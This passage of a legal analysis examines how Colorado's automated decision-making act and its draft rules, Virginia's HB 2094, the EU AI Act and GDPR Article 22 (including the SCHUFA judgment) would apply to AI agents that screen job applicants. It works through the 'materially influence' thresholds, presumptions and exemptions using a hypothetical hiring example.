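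The use policy is a separate obstacle. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), an amendment to the state's first act, required only a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. The current act requires a ban on using generated content in consequential decisions, and leading vendors have not banned this use outright. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy, in force from September 2025, treated résumé screening and loan approvals as high-risk uses. For these uses in consumer-facing products, it required a qualified professional to review the result and the customer to disclose the use of AI.

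OpenAI's policy permitted hiring and credit decisions with human review, and Anthropic's permitted them with safeguards. Conditional permission isn't a prohibition, so an assistant sold under either policy would fail Colorado's test regardless of what its users typed. A vendor could fix this by adding an outright ban on these decisions to its policy, and the act does not require the vendor to enforce the ban.

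The assistant is therefore probably ADMT. When the recruiter relies on it enough to influence her choice, it becomes covered ADMT and her company becomes a deployer. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defined "deploy" as using covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision, so a company can deploy a tool without a purchase order or an official launch.

### "Specifically intended" in Virginia

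Virginia's bill defined high-risk systems more narrowly than Colorado's 2024 act. It covered systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one, while Colorado's act covered any system that did so "when deployed", regardless of its maker's intent. The two measures were otherwise similar. According to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025), Virginia's bill excluded every category of technology that Colorado's act did and also excluded autonomous vehicles.

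The law firm Alston & Bird concluded that the bill might not cover a system whose developer did not intend a high-risk use, even if a deployer used it that way. The privacy group EPIC opposed the bill partly because of this reliance on intent. *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (EPIC, 2025) warned that companies could decide for themselves that the bill didn't cover them. EPIC somewhat overstated the loophole by quoting only "specifically intended to autonomously make". The rest of the definition also covered systems meant to be a substantial factor in someone else's decision, so a tool built to score applicants for a recruiter would not have been excluded just because a human made the decision.

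The definition did not specify whose intention counted. Alston & Bird assumed it was the developer's, which is the natural reading for an off-the-shelf product. But a Virginia employer might connect a general model to its applicant database and write standing instructions for screening candidates. The employer would then have made a system specifically intended for hiring, even though the model's developer had no such purpose. It is much harder to argue that a recruiter who types one sentence into an office assistant has made a system. The word "specifically" would probably have kept her assistant outside the bill, even if the assistant affected applicants in the same way as a hiring product.

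### Agents as AI systems in the EU

The word "agent" appears nowhere in the AI Act, as the security company Netskope notes in its guide *Agents and the EU Act* (2026). The Act regulates "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines these as machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions "that can influence ...".

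For some months it was unclear whether agents met this definition. The Commission first said only that the risk-based rules applied "to the extent that AI agents are AI systems". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked it to clarify. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported his warning that the definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions. Colorado's word "output" raises the same doubt.

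Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in April 2026 that the EU's AI Act covers agents. In *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted her as saying that they "mainly" have elements of general-purpose AI. By 12 May the Commission had put a similar answer in its official FAQ, according to *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA. In that title, "AI brokers" means AI agents and "RIA" means the AI Act.

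The European Commission's FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as typically a general-purpose model with some form of interface, which together make an AI system. It concludes that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" but calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. It gives function calls (also known as tool calls) as an example of an agent's actions but does not state that they are outputs.

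Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act gives more support than Colorado's text for treating an agent's action as an output, because it lists decisions among the outputs and refers to their influence on virtual environments. When an agent closes a file, it produces a decision that changes a database.

Virkkunen's "mainly" could mislead, because the Act treats models and systems separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a working paper on compliance, identifies the AI system as the Act's main regulatory unit. The high-risk duties apply to systems. The rules on general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the safety of the most capable models, and they don't help an applicant in Munich whose file an agent closed.

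Article 50 already applies to the Munich agent. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission's guidelines on the article, which Netskope quotes, include agents that manage correspondence or make bookings. The 150 applicants who get a message about missing details should therefore learn that an AI wrote to them. Handling personal information does not by itself make an agent high-risk, although Netskope suggests that it does. An agent that books a taxi for a patient handles such information, but the Annex III list does not cover it.

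### Intended purpose and the prompt

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A provider must assess whether that use is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses before it puts the system on the market. But a general-purpose agent gets its task later, from a prompt the provider never sees, and the model then chooses the steps.

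The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, address part of this problem. The guidelines do not bind courts. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted the banned use.

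Under this approach, the Munich counterpart of the general assistant is high-risk if its maker advertises it for "any task in your company" and doesn't rule out hiring. A policy that allows résumé screening with human review would count against the provider here too, because it confirms that the provider expects the assistant to be used for screening. The same wording would therefore bring an assistant under Colorado's act and, if the draft is adopted in its current form, into the EU's high-risk class.

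The draft may go further than the Act allows. Article 3(12) refers to the use "intended by the provider", and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A provider could object that the Commission has turned some foreseeable uses into intended ones. The Commission could fairly reply that sales materials help define the intended use under Article 3(12), so a firm that sells an agent for everything has little ground to object when a customer uses it for hiring. The Commission also accepts, in the draft's footnote about software for comparing tenders, that a system isn't high-risk just because it could in theory be used to evaluate a self-employed person.

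Providers will probably respond by clearly excluding hiring, credit and the other listed uses in all their materials. The assistant would then not be high-risk when it reached the market, and an employer who told it to "sort these applicants" would be using it outside its purpose. The employer might change that purpose by doing so and take on a provider's duties under Article 25, but it is unclear whether one prompt is enough.

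Purpose-built agents are easier to classify. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include one that scores applicants' answers and ranks applicants for interview invitations, which closely matches the outside assessment tool in the Munich example. Article 6(3) exempts a calendar tool that only matches people's availability and a tool that acknowledges applications by email. The hiring agent's interview booking is different because it allocates 40 slots among 90 people.

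A vendor might try to split a hiring agent into exempt modules, one to read CVs, another to send messages and a third to fill the calendar. The European Commission's draft would assess them as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and it expressly extends this to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions". This addresses linked steps more directly than anything in Colorado's definition. The approach works less well when no vendor designed the combination, because the draft refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose. A general agent can find a CV reader and a calendar among its available tools and link them for the first time in response to a prompt, in which case the model has configured the components itself.

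### Whether definitions by use are enough

There is a good case that Colorado's approach already covers agents without special wording. A court would only have to ask whether a firm used the system's output to decide something about a person, not what the developer intended, and a vendor could not avoid the question with a disclaimer. A statutory definition of "agent" might also go out of date quickly. The European Commission notes in its FAQ that people use the term for different things and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still shifting.

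Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's definition of ADMT is broader than those in comparable laws and covers ordinary business activity. The definition is very broad, and even a thermostat that learns one resident's habits comes close to meeting it. But the main duties apply only when the software influences a consequential decision, so the breadth has little effect on a firm until it uses the software in hiring, lending or another listed field.

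A more serious objection is that a firm may not know in time that it is using covered technology. Colorado requires a deployer to give notice before it uses covered ADMT in a consequential decision. If a recruiter's prompt turns an office assistant into covered ADMT, her company was required to notify the applicants before she entered it. The company could post a general notice with every vacancy, which the act allows, but applicants would learn little from a notice that appears whether or not anyone uses AI.

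An agent can also make a covered decision that nobody asked for. Suppose a manager tells an AI office assistant to clear his inbox. The assistant finds eleven job applications with missing documents, writes to the senders and archives the applications of those who don't answer. The manager may never learn that anyone applied. Colorado's basic definition fits because the agent's output determined what happened to the eleven applicants. Virginia's bill would not have applied, because no one specifically intended a hiring decision. In the EU, the result would depend on how the provider had marketed the assistant.

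In Colorado, a developer owes its customers documentation only if someone marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the ADMT to materially influence a consequential decision. So the company whose recruiter used an office assistant to sort 400 people may have to explain the assistant's role to those she turned down, even though the vendor has no duty to tell the company how the assistant works.

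## How much influence Colorado and Virginia require

Colorado and Virginia each set a minimum level of influence that an agent's output must have on a decision. Below that level, the agent's user has no duties, even if the agent is covered technology working in a covered field. Both tests measure how much weight the decision-maker gave the output, but in the hiring example, the recruiter did not consider 360 of the 400 applicants at all.

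### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 act set a low minimum for an AI system's influence on a decision. It covered a system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. A score that a recruiter only glanced at would have qualified if it could have changed the decision, even if it didn't.

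Virginia's House Bill 2094 used the same term but defined it more strictly. The output still had to come from an AI system and be capable of altering the outcome, but it also had to be the "principal basis" for the decision. A recruiter who held an interview and also looked at a score could truthfully have said that the interview was her principal basis. Her employer would have had no duties under the bill, even if the score had decided a close case.

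Colorado's current act replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which has two parts. An ADMT output must be a "non-de minimis factor" used in making the decision, and it must affect the outcome. It can affect the outcome by ranking, scoring or classifying a person, recommending a result, constraining the choice or "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone decides. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

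The working group's March draft already contained the new term, and Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* called it a higher bar than the old one. It is higher in one respect, because the output now has to affect the outcome, while under the 2024 act the output only had to be something that could have changed the outcome.

The list of examples makes this requirement easier to meet than it sounds, because a tool that changes how a decision is made also counts. When 400 people apply for five jobs, 395 will be rejected under any process. If rejected applicants had to show that they would have got the job without the agent, the act would protect almost nobody. They only need to show that the agent constrained the choice, ranked them or did something similar that mattered to how the employer decided.

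The act does not define "de minimis", which in ordinary legal use means too small to matter. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, noted the missing definition in a July letter and asked for a standard based on meaningful human involvement. The attorney general's staff instead proposed two definitions of the phrase and invited comments on both.

### The two standards proposed in August

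Under Standard 1 in the Colorado Department of Law's August notice, a factor is de minimis if it has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. A factor can be more than de minimis even if others played a more significant role. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may also be de minimis if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

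Standard 2 therefore brought back the words "substantial factor" three months after the repeal, but without the definition that had made them easy to satisfy. Suppose a score accounts for about a fifth of a recruiter's judgment and an interview for the rest. The score counts under Standard 1 because a fifth is not trifling, but it may not count under Standard 2 because the interview played a much larger role.

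Both standards presume influence under the same conditions, unless the deployer shows otherwise. The presumption applies to an output that constrains a set of options, sets a threshold or produces a rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or other inference. The output must relate to the individual and be consistent with the outcome. The decision-maker must also have reviewed it, or someone must have used it "to screen data made available to the decision-maker". *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a note by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, observes that this description fits most screening tools in applicant tracking systems and most résumé-ranking software.

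The standards differ in how a deployer can rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is de minimis if | Its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| Evidence for the deployer | The decision-maker recorded her own judgment before the output was available, never viewed the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with it, and she had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis |
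| Recruiter sees a low score, then interviews and rejects the candidate | Hard to rebut without a record of her earlier view | Fairly easy to rebut with a record of the interview |

Standard 1 also allows other persuasive evidence of independent judgment, so the employer of the recruiter in the last row could still show that she judged independently. But it counts against the employer that she saw the score first and reached a result that matched it. Byte Back concluded that, with today's workflows, firms would find it easier to stay outside the act under Standard 2. That is clearly right for a recruiter who sees a score and then does her own work.

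### The October draft and the adopted rules

The department chose Standard 2 in its October interim draft. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported the choice. He also welcomed the draft's longer list of grounds for rebuttal, which included hard cut-offs that a firm applies consistently and other evidence from the time of the decision.

The rules that the attorney general adopted in November were not yet final in early December, according to Staney. Under Rule 6.2 as he quotes it, the presumption covers an output, such as a score or recommendation, that is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and expertise to do so, which are grounds from Standard 2. The employer can also point to a decision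 that went against the output, which was a ground under Standard 1. A new factor is whether the reviewer "had the time reasonably necessary" for the work.

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score, the rules still presume that the score influenced her, because she saw it while deciding. She can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of her review, but she can't if she hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

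This example suits a firm that uses software to help a manager compare a few finalists. The wording of the presumption matters more for an agent that removes most applicants before the manager starts. In August, the presumption covered output that screens what the decision-maker sees. Staney quotes only part of Rule 6.2, and the quoted words mention review by the deployer but not screening. If the department dropped the screening clause, the presumption would still cover applicants the employer reviewed, but perhaps not those its agent screened out. The attorney general could still prove influence under the statute, but would have to do so from the agent's records.

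The change from "decision-maker" to "Deployer" may help him a little. The deployer is the company, so a review by any employee who monitors the agent could count, even if that employee has no say in hiring.

### The 360 under the presumption

With the screening clause in place, the presumption treats the groups in the Denver example very differently.

The presumption does little for the 35 people whom the recruiter interviewed and turned down. The agent's output about each of them was an interview slot. That output is favorable, so it isn't consistent with a rejection, and the presumption doesn't apply to it. If the recruiter also saw their assessment scores, the presumption could apply to a low score, but under Standard 2 or the adopted rules her interview notes would probably rebut the presumption.

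The presumption closely fits the 50 people whom the agent assessed but did not invite. The agent used their scores to decide whose details reached the recruiter, and the outcome matched the scores. How the employer can respond depends on the standard, and here Byte Back's comparison no longer holds. Under Standard 1, relevant evidence includes that the decision-maker "did not view the ADMT output". The recruiter never viewed any of these 50 scores. Read literally, Standard 1 could let the employer rebut the presumption by proving that no person looked at the scores, even though that is what makes the case serious.

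A court would probably avoid that result. The presumption expressly covers output that screens data before it reaches the decision-maker, so it would make little sense if an employer could defeat it by showing that she never saw the output. The list also describes what evidence "may show", so no item on it has to be conclusive. Still, the employer can make this argument under Standard 1 and has no equivalent under Standard 2, which requires it to show that someone reviewed substantial other information about the applicant. Nobody did. The standard that business groups preferred is therefore worse for an employer whose agent acts alone, although it is better for one whose recruiters do their own reviews.

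The 110 applicants who did not reply in time also meet the conditions of the presumption, because closing a file leaves the recruiter with one fewer option. The employer would probably answer that it applied a fixed rule. Standard 1 recognizes a decision based on "previously documented and consistently applied" factors, and the October draft also added hard cut-offs.

A 48-hour limit is documented if it appears in the agent's written instructions, but not if the model chose it during the task. In both cases, the agent may apply the limit inconsistently, closing one incomplete file and letting another go forward. The employer would have to check how the agent treated every incomplete file, including those of people who were later interviewed, before it could claim to have applied one rule.

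It might also call the closure a clerical use, which the act excludes from material influence. Recording that a date is missing is clerical, but ending a person's application for that reason is harder to describe that way, even though both steps use the same kind of tool call.

For the 200 applicants who never reached assessment, the result again depends on how the agent picked its 90. If it compared all 290 remaining files and chose the most promising, it classified everyone, and the presumption applies to the 200 as well. If it took files in order of arrival, each output concerned only the applicant it sent forward. The presumption requires an output that "pertains to the individual", so the 200 would have to rely on the statute alone. The statute's definition includes constraining how a decision is made and does not require the output to pertain to the person who lost out. The 200 could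 argue that choosing 90 people for a limited number of places constrained the decision about everyone else.

### Objections to the presumption

The Chamber objected most strongly to the condition that an output be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw wrote in October that the condition "conflates correlation with causation", a point he had also made in the Chamber's September comment. He argued that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so the rule penalizes accurate tools and removes a reason to have people check them. He added that the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, and that agreement alone doesn't show that it did.

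He is right as a matter of logic. If a tool and a good recruiter both reject an applicant who lacks a nursing licence, their agreement is no evidence that the recruiter relied on the tool. But the rules only presume influence, and the employer is better placed than anyone else to show what its recruiter did. A rejected applicant can't see whether the recruiter opened her CV. The main burden on an employer with a real review process is keeping records, although Staney doubts that many hiring teams could produce them today.

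Crenshaw wanted the department to strike the consistency condition and use the grounds for rebuttal as the main test. Striking the condition alone would widen the presumption to cover outputs that the decision-maker had rejected. The adopted rules may have moved in that direction, since the trigger that Staney quotes does not mention consistency, and a decision against the output is now one of the employer's grounds for rebuttal. If the full rule works this way, the employer has to prove that the decision went against the output, whereas before the attorney general had to show that the decision was consistent with it.

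None of this helps much with the 360 applicants whose files the agent closed or held back. Crenshaw's reviewer might have reached the same result without the software, but the agent's actions kept the recruiter from seeing these files, so no reviewer formed an independent view that could match the agent's.

Other business groups wanted a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, correctly pointed out in July that Colorado's threshold is well below California's test of substantial replacement, and Zweifel-Keegan also describes Colorado's approach as broader. CCIA asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act where a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if they consult the output. But Colorado's legislature chose to cover technology that only guides or assists, and the department can't replace that choice by rule. CCIA's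 proposal would also be hard to apply to an agent. The Denver recruiter had full authority over hiring and could have opened any of the 400 files, but she had no reason to open the 360 because nothing indicated that they needed attention.

In September SIFMA (2026) asked the department to strengthen Standard 2 and to specify that automated sorting of files for human review is not material influence. This is reasonable for the unusual loan applications that a bank sends to an officer, since a person decides each of them. It is much less reasonable for the files that the software leaves out. In the hiring example, the agent sorted 40 people for human review and eliminated everyone else. A rule based only on how those 40 were treated would exempt the elimination of the others, which did the most harm.

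In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the consumer and privacy groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay supported the definition of "materially influence" as enacted. Their call for a broad reading mainly concerned the term "consequential decision". They asked the department to make clear that a firm does not escape the act by having a human "rubber stamp" the result. They also argued that the department should read the remaining rights broadly because lawmakers had already weakened the act considerably to ease the burden on business.

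Their more practical argument is that, without a disclosure, a person has to establish for herself that a firm used automated technology on her and how it affected the decision. That is a good reason for a low threshold in an act whose main duties are to inform people and reconsider decisions. A firm that crosses the threshold owes a rejected applicant an explanation and, if commercially reasonable, a review, but it has not admitted wrongdoing. The argument would be weaker if crossing the threshold exposed firms to damages, as the Chamber seems to assume in its concern about penalties for accuracy.

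A low threshold can also make notices less informative. If employers send the same notice after every rejection because some software always played a part, applicants whom an agent rejected without review will get the same message as those whom a manager interviewed twice.

### Decisions with no human in them

The Denver employer could also let the agent hire the five without the recruiter. The act applies only if an output is a "factor" used in making a decision, and the employer might argue that a factor is something a decider weighs, so an output that is itself the decision can't be one. On that reading, the most automated employer would have the fewest duties.

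That argument should fail. The definition of ADMT covers output that someone uses "to make" a decision, as well as to guide or assist one. It would also be odd to call the only factor in a decision too small to count. SIFMA's July letter supports this reading, although SIFMA was asking for something else. SIFMA complained that the act's definitions do not, on their face, distinguish wholly automated processes from those that involve people, which would mean the act covers both.

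The presumption fits full automation less well. Its August wording applies only when a decision-maker reviews an output or receives data that the output has screened. Without such a person, the attorney general would have to prove influence directly. That should be easy if the employer kept agent records showing that the agent made the choice and nobody intervened.

An employer might instead claim that the agent is the decision-maker. Before it passed over the 50 applicants, the agent had read their CVs as well as their scores from the outside assessment tool. The employer could say that the agent reviewed substantial other information, had the authority to decide and understood the subject, so the score was de minimis under Standard 2. Even if a court accepted this, the argument would not help the employer, because the agent's own choice is also an ADMT output. It might help the outside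 company, which could then say that its score did not materially influence anyone's application.

### Adding outputs together

Each of the 110 and each of the 50 lost her chance through one identifiable step, but some applicants lose theirs through many small ones. Suppose the agent ranks the 290 remaining applicants and moves one of them down a place for each of eight minor flaws, such as a short gap between jobs or a typing error. She falls from 85th to 93rd and misses the top 90, who go to assessment. She would still have missed out, at 92nd, if the agent had ignored only one of the flaws, but she would have got through if it had ignored all eight.

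None of the eight outputs, taken separately, changed what happened to her. Colorado's definition refers to "an ADMT output" in both of its parts, so an employer could argue that at least one output has to meet the test alone. But under Colorado's general rules for reading statutes, the singular includes the plural. The act also defines covered ADMT as technology used to materially influence a decision, so the influence belongs to the technology as a whole. In many systems the question won't arise, because the software combines the small adjustments into a total score or final ranking, which is itself an output.

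Standard 2 makes the question harder because it compares "the ADMT output" with other factors that are independent of it. If a court compared each of the eight demotions with the other seven, each would look minor, and the employer could call all eight de minimis. The adopted rules use a similar phrase, crediting a review of information "other than the ADMT output". The department could have avoided the problem by stating that outputs from the same system, or from systems that pass results to each other, are not independent. A court could reach the same result by noticing that all eight came from one agent doing one job.

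The employer would have had a better argument under Virginia's bill, because only one basis can be the principal one. If an employer used three AI systems and each contributed about a third to the result, it could have argued that none of them was the principal basis. A court might have counted the three systems' output together, since the bill treated any AI-generated content that served as the principal basis as a substantial factor. But the bill defined that factor by reference to an AI system, so the employer would have had a textual reason to object to combining them.

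The share of rejections at each step is a poor guide to how much influence that step had. In the hiring example, the 360 people left at three cuts:

| Cut | People who reached it | People removed | Share of those who reached it | Share of the 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply within 48 hours | 400 | 110 | 28% | 31% |
| Not sent for assessment | 290 | 200 | 69% | 56% |
| No interview slot | 90 | 50 | 56% | 14% |

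The act defines a consequential decision as one about a consumer, so the role of the assessment scores depends on what the output did to each person. For someone among the 50, the score may have been the whole reason she got no interview, regardless of how many applicants had left before. An employer might argue from the last column that the scores played a small role, since only about 14% of the exclusions happened after assessment. That share is low because most applicants had already gone, and the cut still removed more than half of the people who reached it.

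About 56% of the exclusions happened at the cut where the employer has the strongest argument that it owes nobody an explanation, because the agent may simply have stopped working through the queue.

Small differences between groups can also add up over several cuts. In 1978 guidelines, US federal agencies treated a selection rate for one racial, ethnic or sex group below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as a sign of adverse impact. If each of the three cuts passes women at 92% of the rate for men, each is above that 80% line. But across all three, women pass at 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78%, of the rate for men, which is below the line. With 200 men and 200 women applying, men would get an average of 22.5 of the 40 interview slots and women 17.5.

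After two such cuts the figure is still about 85%, and the third takes it below 80%. To stay at 80% or above, a chain of three cuts needs a ratio of about 93% at each cut, and a chain of ten needs about 98%. The calculation assumes that every cut disadvantages the same group. If a later step favored women, the overall gap would shrink.

The 1978 guidelines told employers to look at the whole selection process first and to examine its separate parts if the overall result showed a problem. An employer that tested only its agent's individual tools would miss the overall figure of 78%. Colorado's act requires neither test, because lawmakers dropped the duty of care against discrimination. The four-fifths figure is relevant to claims under ordinary discrimination law, but not to the meaning of "materially influence". Even in those claims, one hiring round would prove little, because a gap of five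 slots out of 40 could easily arise by chance. An employer or regulator would need to combine results from many rounds in which the agent worked in the same way, but an agent that chooses its own steps may have worked differently from one round to the next.

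## How much influence EU law requires

The employer in Munich faces two tests of how much software influences its hiring decisions. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system judges in advance whether that kind of system materially influences decisions. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority or a court later reviews one applicant's case and decides whether software alone determined the outcome.

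### Four exemptions from the high-risk class

Article 6(3) of the AI Act takes some systems out of the high-risk class even though their intended purpose is on the Annex III list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
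- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment

Colorado's law uses "materially influence" to describe how an output affected a decision about one person. The AI Act uses almost the same phrase to describe what a product is meant to do, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that the product affected her. The AI Act's preamble explains material influence as an impact on the substance of decision-making, "whether human or automated", which makes it hard to argue that an output can't influence a decision in which no human took part.

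In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats the four conditions as the whole test, so a system that meets one of them needs no separate risk assessment. But the Commission would read each condition narrowly and in light of the general rule on material influence. The harm to the 110 applicants whose files the agent closed would therefore still be a reason to doubt that closing a file is a "narrow procedural task".

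According to the draft, human involvement also has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. It can help show that the system's own task is minor, but a provider can't claim an exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The second and third conditions hardly matter for the Munich hiring agent, because both depend on finished human work, and no human has assessed anyone when the agent starts. By contrast, a tool that audits last year's anonymised hiring decisions for inconsistencies could meet the third condition.

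### Presenting each step as preparatory

A provider could still describe every step the agent takes as procedural or preparatory.

| Step | What the provider could claim | Likely result under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to 150 applicants about missing details | Narrow procedural task | Exempt if a separate product did only this |
| Closing 110 files | Narrow procedural task | Doubtful, because it ends applications |
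| Choosing 90 of 290 files | Preparatory task | High-risk if the agent compared the applicants |
| Scoring the 90 | Preparatory task | High-risk |
| Allocating 40 interview slots | Scheduling, a narrow procedural task | High-risk, because there are fewer slots than applicants |

The provider's best claim is that sending the messages is a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's examples of what may be such a task include a system that flags incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant. That example ends with the applicant completing the form, so it doesn't cover a system that also sets a deadline and closes the file.

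For preparatory tasks, the Commission looks at the task's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". This works for a tool that fetches the relevant legal provisions for an official, but it works badly for an agent. The agent's choice of 90 files comes several steps before the recruiter hires anyone, so it looks remote and harmless by that measure. Yet no human made a later decision about the 200 applicants the agent left out.

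The draft's treatment of searching has a similar weakness. The Commission would exempt a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but not a tool that finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist. For the exempt tool, the Commission assumes that a human runs the search. If the agent searches the database and forwards only the results, the agent and the database together do the same thing as the shortlisting tool.

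The Commission would assess linked components together. A procedural function would keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The agent's intake step fails that test because it determines which files are available to assess. But in one paragraph the Commission denies the exemption to any component of an "agentic" system, whatever the system is for. That is probably careless drafting, since an earlier paragraph requires the linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose.

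### The profiling rule

Under the last part of Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

The Munich agent almost certainly meets all three, because it reads CVs, compares applicants' suitability and uses their scores to allocate interviews. In the draft, the European Commission reaches the same conclusion about a tool that sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk after a background check. Because the rule applies to the system as a whole, one profiling step makes the entire agent high-risk. The agent's evaluation of other applicants would therefore also benefit the 110 people whose files it closed without evaluating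 them.

The Commission accepts that simply classifying people by age, sex or height need not count as profiling, because profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. An agent that processes applications and books interviews strictly in order of arrival might not profile anyone. A separate intake agent that only checks applications for missing dates might not either.

That distinction is hard to apply to a language model. If the intake agent closes a file because 48 hours have passed, it has applied a time limit. But if it closes the file because it takes the applicant's silence as a sign that she has lost interest, it has inferred something about her interests or likely behaviour, which is profiling. The tool call is the same in both cases. To be sure of the exemption, a provider would have to enforce the deadline in ordinary code instead of letting the model decide whether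 to close the file.

Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, warned in July that some businesses may need to reassess systems they had concluded were not covered because a person makes the final decision and the software only sorts or prepares the material.

### Registration after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus did not change the four conditions or the profiling rule. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows three new paragraphs in Article 6. Two specify which systems count as safety components, and the third concerns products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks other than health and safety risks.

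A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before marketing the system and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it with a simplified procedure, according to the law firm Cooley.

This matters because the provider assesses its own system, and nobody has to approve its conclusion first. If it concludes that its intake agent is exempt, neither the provider nor the employer has to meet most of the high-risk duties. The database at least gives regulators and customers a list of these claims to check. A market surveillance authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified one to get around the rules.

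### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", with no list of products and no exemption for preparatory tasks. Taken literally, "solely" would make the article easy to avoid, since a firm could have an employee sign whatever the software produced. The leading case on how far a firm can avoid the article this way is the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA.

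SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that person will behave as others in the group have. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ in the judgment, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

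OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

On 7 December 2023 the Court answered yes. It went through three conditions:

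- **A decision.** The Court found the word broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the Court treated this condition as met.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court relied on that finding.

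The Court considered the lender's reliance on the score only under the third condition. It applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, which involved no human. Having a bank employee read the score and sign the refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

The Court also relied on the article's purpose. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would be treated as preparation and would escape the article's limits and safeguards, even though it had largely determined the refusal. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank generally could not explain it because it didn't have the information. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and warned that firms could use it to circumvent Article 22.

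The Court of Justice described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman explained in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA therefore needed its own exception. The only possible one was a provision of German data protection law, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was valid, partly because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

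The judgment doesn't define how strongly a decision must rely on a score, as a commentary on Mondaq also points out. The Court referred at one point to a "determining role", which is close to the "principal basis" that Virginia's bill would have required. A score that determines the outcome in nearly every case is enough, but the judgment gives little guidance on one that does so in half of them.

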